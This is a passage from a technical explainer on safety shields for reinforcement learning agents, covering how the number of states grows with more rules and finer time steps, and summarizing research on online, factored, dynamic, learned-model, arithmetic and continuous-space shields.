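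In LTL, the designer joins ten short formulas with "and", one for each pump, and an eleventh pump adds one more formula. In a single hand-built automaton, an eleventh pump would triple the number of safe states to 177,147, and the designer would have to redo every transition. It is better to draw a small automaton for each pump and let a program combine them. Direct construction handles additional rules as easily as LTL does if the designer keeps the rules separate.

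The program often doesn't need to combine the monitors. It can run ten monitors in parallel, with ten table lookups per step, and report a violation when any monitor enters its error state. This is enough to count violations, end episodes or assign penalties. A neural network can also take the ten monitor states as separate inputs.

Preventing violations is harder because rules can conflict. In the water tank example, the valve must keep each setting for 50 seconds. One shield could enforce this rule together with "never overflow", and another could enforce it with "never run dry". Both shields exist because the agent can satisfy the first pair of rules by leaving the valve closed forever and the second by leaving it open forever.

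Suppose the valve is closed and free to change, and the tank contains 1 litre. The first shield permits only *close*, because opening the valve could add 100 litres before the agent may close it again. The second permits only *open*, because the last litre could drain away within a second. No action satisfies both shields. At 2 litres, the only action both permit is *close*, but choosing it can lead to the dead end at 1 litre, so 2 litres is unsafe too. Repeating the argument eliminates every level. After intersecting the permitted actions of separate shields, a program must therefore also remove the dead ends.

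The environment can also keep the number of combinations small. If the ten rules concern ten kinds of hazard in a grid, and each cell has at most one kind, then at most one of the ten counts is above zero at any time. Only 1 + 10 × 2 = 21 of the 59,049 joint states can occur.

### Longer delays

The automaton for the tank's three-second valve rule has seven safe states when a step lasts one second. With steps of a tenth of a second, the valve must keep its setting for 30 steps, and the automaton needs 61 safe states. The formula also grows, because each half of the formula must cover 29 further steps instead of two. A designer who builds the automaton in code can create the extra states with a loop.

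The tank model must also be finer, because the level now changes by at most 0.2 litres per step. With levels in tenths of a litre, the game has about 60,000 combinations of level and valve state instead of 600, even though the tank and the rule are the same.

Delays and additional rules compound each other's effect on the number of states. Ten independent valves have about 60 million joint states with one-second steps, and about 6 × 10¹⁷ with steps of a tenth of a second. Some delays need many states even in a single rule. For example, requiring q to hold exactly n steps after each p takes 2ⁿ safe states, whether the automaton is translated or built directly.

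### Computing the shield during the run

Several methods avoid solving the full game in advance. Most experiments on them use invariants such as "never collide", so the results show how well the methods work in large or unknown environments but provide less evidence about large rule sets and long delays.

One approach is to compute the shield only for the agent's next decision. In *Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, Könighofer, Rudolf and colleagues (2022) tested this in a two-player version of the computer game *Snake*. Their rule, written as an LTL formula, was that the agent's snake must never crash into the other snake or itself.

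The agent chooses a direction only at crossings. While its snake moves along a corridor, the program prepares the next choice:

1. It works out where the other snake might be when the agent reaches the crossing, using a model of how likely the opponent is to choose each direction.
2. For each corridor the agent could take next, it explores a fixed number of further steps, called the horizon, and computes the lowest collision risk the agent can achieve.
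3. It blocks the corridors whose risk is too high compared with the safest one.

The shield always leaves the safest corridor open, so the agent never reaches a state where no action is allowed. If the opponent chooses a direction in the meantime, the program can update the risks.

The researchers timed 200 such computations for each horizon. Up to a horizon of 17 steps, all took less than a second. At 20 steps the average was below a second, but the slowest took about three seconds. Near 30 steps the average exceeded 10 seconds and the slowest took minutes, because the computing time grows exponentially with the horizon. Making the snakes longer had little effect on the computing time, even though it greatly increases the number of possible game positions.

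For comparison, the paper cites an earlier shield for a similar game that covered all states in advance. Computing it took about six hours with a horizon of 10 steps and one opponent. The games and computers were different, so the gap between six hours and one second only roughly indicates how much time online shielding saves.

An agent trained with the shield at a horizon of 15 steps never lost a training game through a collision. After training, it won 96 of 100 games with the shield still in place. An agent trained without a shield won 54 of 100.

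Online shielding no longer guarantees safety for the whole run, because the shield can let the snake enter a trap that closes only after the horizon ends. The method also has no upper limit on its computing time, so Könighofer and colleagues recommend it only where the agent can wait if the shield isn't ready. It would suit a factory robot that spends minutes on each task, but not an agent that has to decide at every step and so leaves almost no time for the computation.

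The shield also has to stay in place after training. When tested without a shield in a harder version of the game, an agent that had trained with one won only 698 of 1,000 games, compared with 870 for an agent that had trained without one. With a shield during the test, they won 906 and 913 games, respectively. Quint and colleagues saw a similar effect in *Space Invaders*.

### Dividing several agents among several shields

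With several agents, the size of the game depends mainly on the number of joint positions. In 2021, Ingy ElSayed-Aly and colleagues proposed dividing the joint state space among several shields, an approach they call factored shielding. They write the safety rule in LTL. Each shield monitors only some of the agents at any time, while a central shield must check the joint action of all of them.

Suppose a designer divides the 15 by 9 grid into three regions of 45 cells and allows at most two robots in each region. A shield for one region then has to cover at most 45² = 2,025 joint positions, plus what can happen at the borders, while a central shield for four robots has to cover 332 million. The robots lose some freedom of movement, because a third robot has to wait outside a region even if it could cross safely.

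ElSayed-Aly and colleagues report that both central and factored shields kept the agents safe during learning without making the learned policies worse, and that factored shields scaled better with the number of agents.

### Obstacles that appear during the run

A robot in unknown territory discovers obstacles as it moves, so the set of unsafe states changes while the shield is running. In *Efficient Dynamic Shielding for Parametric Safety Specifications*, Corsi, Mallik and colleagues (2025) handle this by computing many small shields in advance and combining them when needed. They use direct construction, specifying the rules as sets of safe states. Each set G stands for the invariant "never leave G", and the rule at any moment is a conjunction of some of these invariants.

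In one experiment, a simulated robot sees only a square region around itself. The program divides this region into a grid and treats each cell as a possible obstacle. A 20 by 20 grid has 400 cells and 2⁴⁰⁰ possible combinations of obstacles, far too many to prepare a shield for each, so the program computes one shield per cell. When the robot sees obstacles, the program takes the shields for the occupied cells and keeps only the actions that all of them permit. It then removes dead ends with the same kind of loop that solves an ordinary safety game.

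This gives the same shield as solving the game for the combined rule from scratch. Every action that is safe for the combined rule is also safe for each part, so the intersection contains all the actions the final shield could permit. The loop runs faster because the program has already discarded many unsafe actions.

The researchers measured the preparation time on a personal computer with 32 GB of memory. In the table, the number of grid states follows from the cell sizes for position and heading:

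| Cell size (position, heading) | Grid states, approximately | Time to build the model | Time to compute the shields |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10, 0.30 | 8,400 | 2 min 12 s | 1 min |
| 0.08, 0.25 | 15,700 | 4 min 40 s | 2 min 35 s |
| 0.06, 0.20 | 34,900 | 9 min 35 s | 9 min 25 s |

From the coarsest to the finest grid, the number of states roughly quadruples, while the time to compute the shields grows more than ninefold. The time grows faster than the number of states mostly because the number of shields also rises, from 400 to about 1,100.

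Combining the shields during the run took between a fraction of a second and a few seconds per step on average, across 70 random navigation problems. This was almost always faster than computing a new shield from scratch, and up to five times faster on the finest grid, but it is still slow for a robot whose model has steps of 0.1 seconds.

The robot also needs protection from obstacles it can't see yet, so the program places an artificial fence around the visible region and treats everything beyond it as unsafe. When a newly visible obstacle leaves no safe action under the new shield, the robot keeps using the old one, which is still valid because it keeps the robot inside a region whose obstacles are all known. Corsi and colleagues prove that the robot always has a safe action with this method, provided that it starts in a safe state and the obstacles don't move.

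The robot never hit an obstacle in the experiments, but it sometimes got stuck, since standing still or circling behind a fence satisfies the rule. The grid also makes the shield more restrictive than necessary, because an obstacle that covers part of a cell blocks the whole cell. A finer grid reduces this effect but takes longer to process.

### Learning the environment model from traces

The methods described so far require a model of the environment. In *Dynamic Shielding for Reinforcement Learning in Black-Box Environments*, Waga, Castellano and colleagues (2022) learn a model from the agent's traces. The designer supplies only the safety rule, as a safety automaton.

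The program first arranges the recorded traces in a tree, where traces with the same beginning share a branch. It then merges nodes whose recorded continuations don't contradict each other. If the agent has hit a wall after one history, merging lets the shield block the same action after similar histories, even if the agent has never tried it there. The safety game uses the merged tree as its abstraction, and the program regularly rebuilds the model and the shield during training.

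Early in training, the program has few traces, so almost any two nodes look compatible. Merging them too readily would make the shield block harmless actions, so the program merges compatible nodes only if they also share a long enough continuation. It treats actions the agent hasn't tried as safe, because otherwise the agent could never explore them.

The researchers tested shielding in seven environments, training 30 agents per method in each. In a car-racing game, shielding reduced the number of training episodes with undesired behaviour by about 77% compared with training without a shield. In a 5 by 5 grid with a second, randomly moving robot, the reduction was only about 20%, from 6,996 to 5,623.

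The effect on the final policies varied too. In a taxi game, the share of test episodes without undesired behaviour rose from 57% to 100%, but in the grid with two robots it fell from 80% to 73%. Waga and colleagues suspect that the shield sometimes treated useful actions as dangerous because they resembled dangerous ones. Learning the models and rebuilding the shields lengthened training by up to two and a half hours.

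The shield guarantees safety only once the learned model allows everything the real environment can do. Until then, the agent has to experience some violations for the program to learn from. The method also assumes that the actions of the agent and the environment fully determine the result of each step, so the researchers removed other sources of randomness from their test environments.

*Automata Learning meets Shielding* (Tappler, Pranger and colleagues, 2022) uses a related method that allows for chance by learning a model with transition probabilities. The rule is an LTL formula, G(¬pit). The agent moves through grids with slippery tiles and pits. It observes its exact coordinates, but the model uses only the terrain type and which neighbouring tiles are pits. Places far apart in the grid can therefore share a state, so the model can be smaller than the environment.

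The researchers tested 24 grids, with three layouts in eight sizes each. The program learned a new model and shield after every 1,000 training episodes, and the shield looked two steps ahead. The benefit depended on the size and the layout:

- In the three smallest grids of the "zigzag" layout, where the agent has to pass close to pits, the shield made almost no difference. In the two largest, the unshielded agents still failed to reach the goal consistently after 30,000 episodes, while the shielded ones did better on average.
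- In the "walls" layout, the shield also started to help at the fourth size. In the largest grid, all shielded agents reached the goal consistently after about 18,000 episodes, but the unshielded ones didn't manage this in 30,000.
- In the "slippery shortcuts" layout, the shield made hardly any difference at any size, perhaps because the pits were farther from the best paths.

In the "walls" layout, the learned model was slightly larger than the environment in the three smallest grids and smaller in the other five. Tappler and colleagues note that the shield helped more when the model was smaller relative to the environment. This doesn't prove that the compact model caused the improvement, since the larger grids are also harder for an agent without a shield.

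After training, the designer can make the shield stricter by treating every untried action as a violation, but doing this during training would prevent exploration. Neither the stricter shield nor the original gives an absolute guarantee, because the program estimates the probabilities from a finite number of traces.

### Formulas that contain numbers

In ordinary LTL, the designer must first turn numbers into propositions such as "level above 99". *Shield Synthesis for LTL Modulo Theories* (Rodríguez, Amir and colleagues, 2024) lets formulas compare numbers directly. "Modulo theories" means that a solver with built-in rules for a subject, such as integer arithmetic, determines how the comparisons are related.

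In their example, the environment chooses an integer x at each step and the agent responds with an integer y. Two rules apply at every step:

(x < 10) → X(y > 9)

(x ≥ 10) → (y ≤ x)

The first rule restricts the agent's choice at the next step, while the second restricts its choice at the current one. The table shows the paper's example run:

| Step | x | Proposed y | Requirement on y | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
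| 1 | 15 | 6 | at most 15 | permitted |
| 2 | 15 | 5 | at most 15 | permitted |
| 3 | 7 | 13 | none | permitted |
| 4 | 5 | 16 | above 9 | permitted |
| 5 | 10 | 11 | above 9 and at most 10 | replaced by 10 |

The environment can choose from infinitely many integers, so a program can't list all its moves, but it can group them by the options they leave the agent. The formulas contain the comparisons x < 10, y > 9 and y ≤ x. If x is at least 10, the second rule applies. If x is 9, every y is either above 9 or at most x. If x is 8 or less, the agent can also choose a y that is above x but at most 9. The game therefore needs only three environment moves, and a conventional program for LTL can solve it. When the shield has to correct an action, the solver converts the result back into a number, using the one closest to the agent's proposal if possible.

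With grouping, the size of the game does not depend on the range of the numbers, but the game can still grow quickly with the number of comparisons. Three comparisons have 2³ = 8 combinations of truth values, and each group of environment moves corresponds to a set of these combinations that the agent can choose from. There are 2⁸ = 256 such sets, of which only three occur in the example. Five comparisons give more than four billion sets, though again most may be impossible.

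The program can save time by leaving out environment moves that only give the agent more options than another move does. In the example, it can treat every x below 10 as if it were 9. The shield remains safe but corrects some actions unnecessarily. A second shortcut, following one winning strategy instead of computing the whole winning region, also leads to more corrections.

Rodríguez and colleagues prove that an agent with either kind of shield satisfies the formula, but the guarantee covers only what the formula contains. For the water tank, a designer could write level > 0 without choosing between litres and millilitres, but would also have to include the possible inflow and outflow as assumptions about the environment.

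### Continuous positions and actions

A real robot can choose any speed within its limits and be anywhere in a room. A grid handles this by grouping nearby positions, which requires extra caution. *Realizable Continuous-Space Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Kim, Corsi and colleagues, 2024) avoids the grid by writing the rule as a formula over real numbers.

Before the robot starts, a program checks whether the formula is realizable, meaning that the robot can always find an action that satisfies it, whatever it observes. If the check fails, the designer has to change the rule or the system. During the run, the shield leaves permitted actions alone and replaces others with the closest safe one. Because speeds are continuous, it can reduce a dangerous speed by only as much as needed.

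The paper illustrates such rules with an agent on a line. The agent takes a step a from position x to x + a, which must never be below zero. The paper's simplified formula, (x < 1) → ¬(a < −1), isn't strict enough, because an agent at 0.5 can take a step of −1 and end up at −0.5. The exact condition is x + a ≥ 0, which the agent can always satisfy from a safe position by standing still.

The method can also handle rules with memory. In one example, an agent that has been in a region may not return to it for the next i steps, which keeps it from going in circles. Kim and colleagues describe the agent's movement by stating that if x + a lies in a region now, the agent is in that region at the next step. It would be more natural to compute the position from the previous position and action, but an unrestricted operator for previous values makes realizability undecidable, so the check might never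 finish. They prove that the check always finishes for formulas that designers can rewrite in terms of the next step, which requires that the current state and action fully determine the next values that matter for the rule.

Such a rule still needs memory. With 100 regions and i = 5, the shield has to know the last five regions the agent visited, in order. There would be about nine billion possible sequences if the agent could jump between any two regions, but there are at most 10,800 if it can only move to one of four neighbouring regions.

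The researchers tested the method on a simulated robot that navigates without a map, using measured distances to nearby obstacles. Without a shield, the trained robot reached its target in 98.1% of runs and collided in 1.2%. They report that the shield kept the robot safe without lowering its success rate. The guarantee assumes that the robot moves exactly as the formula predicts, so slipping wheels, for example, could take it to a position the shield had ruled out.
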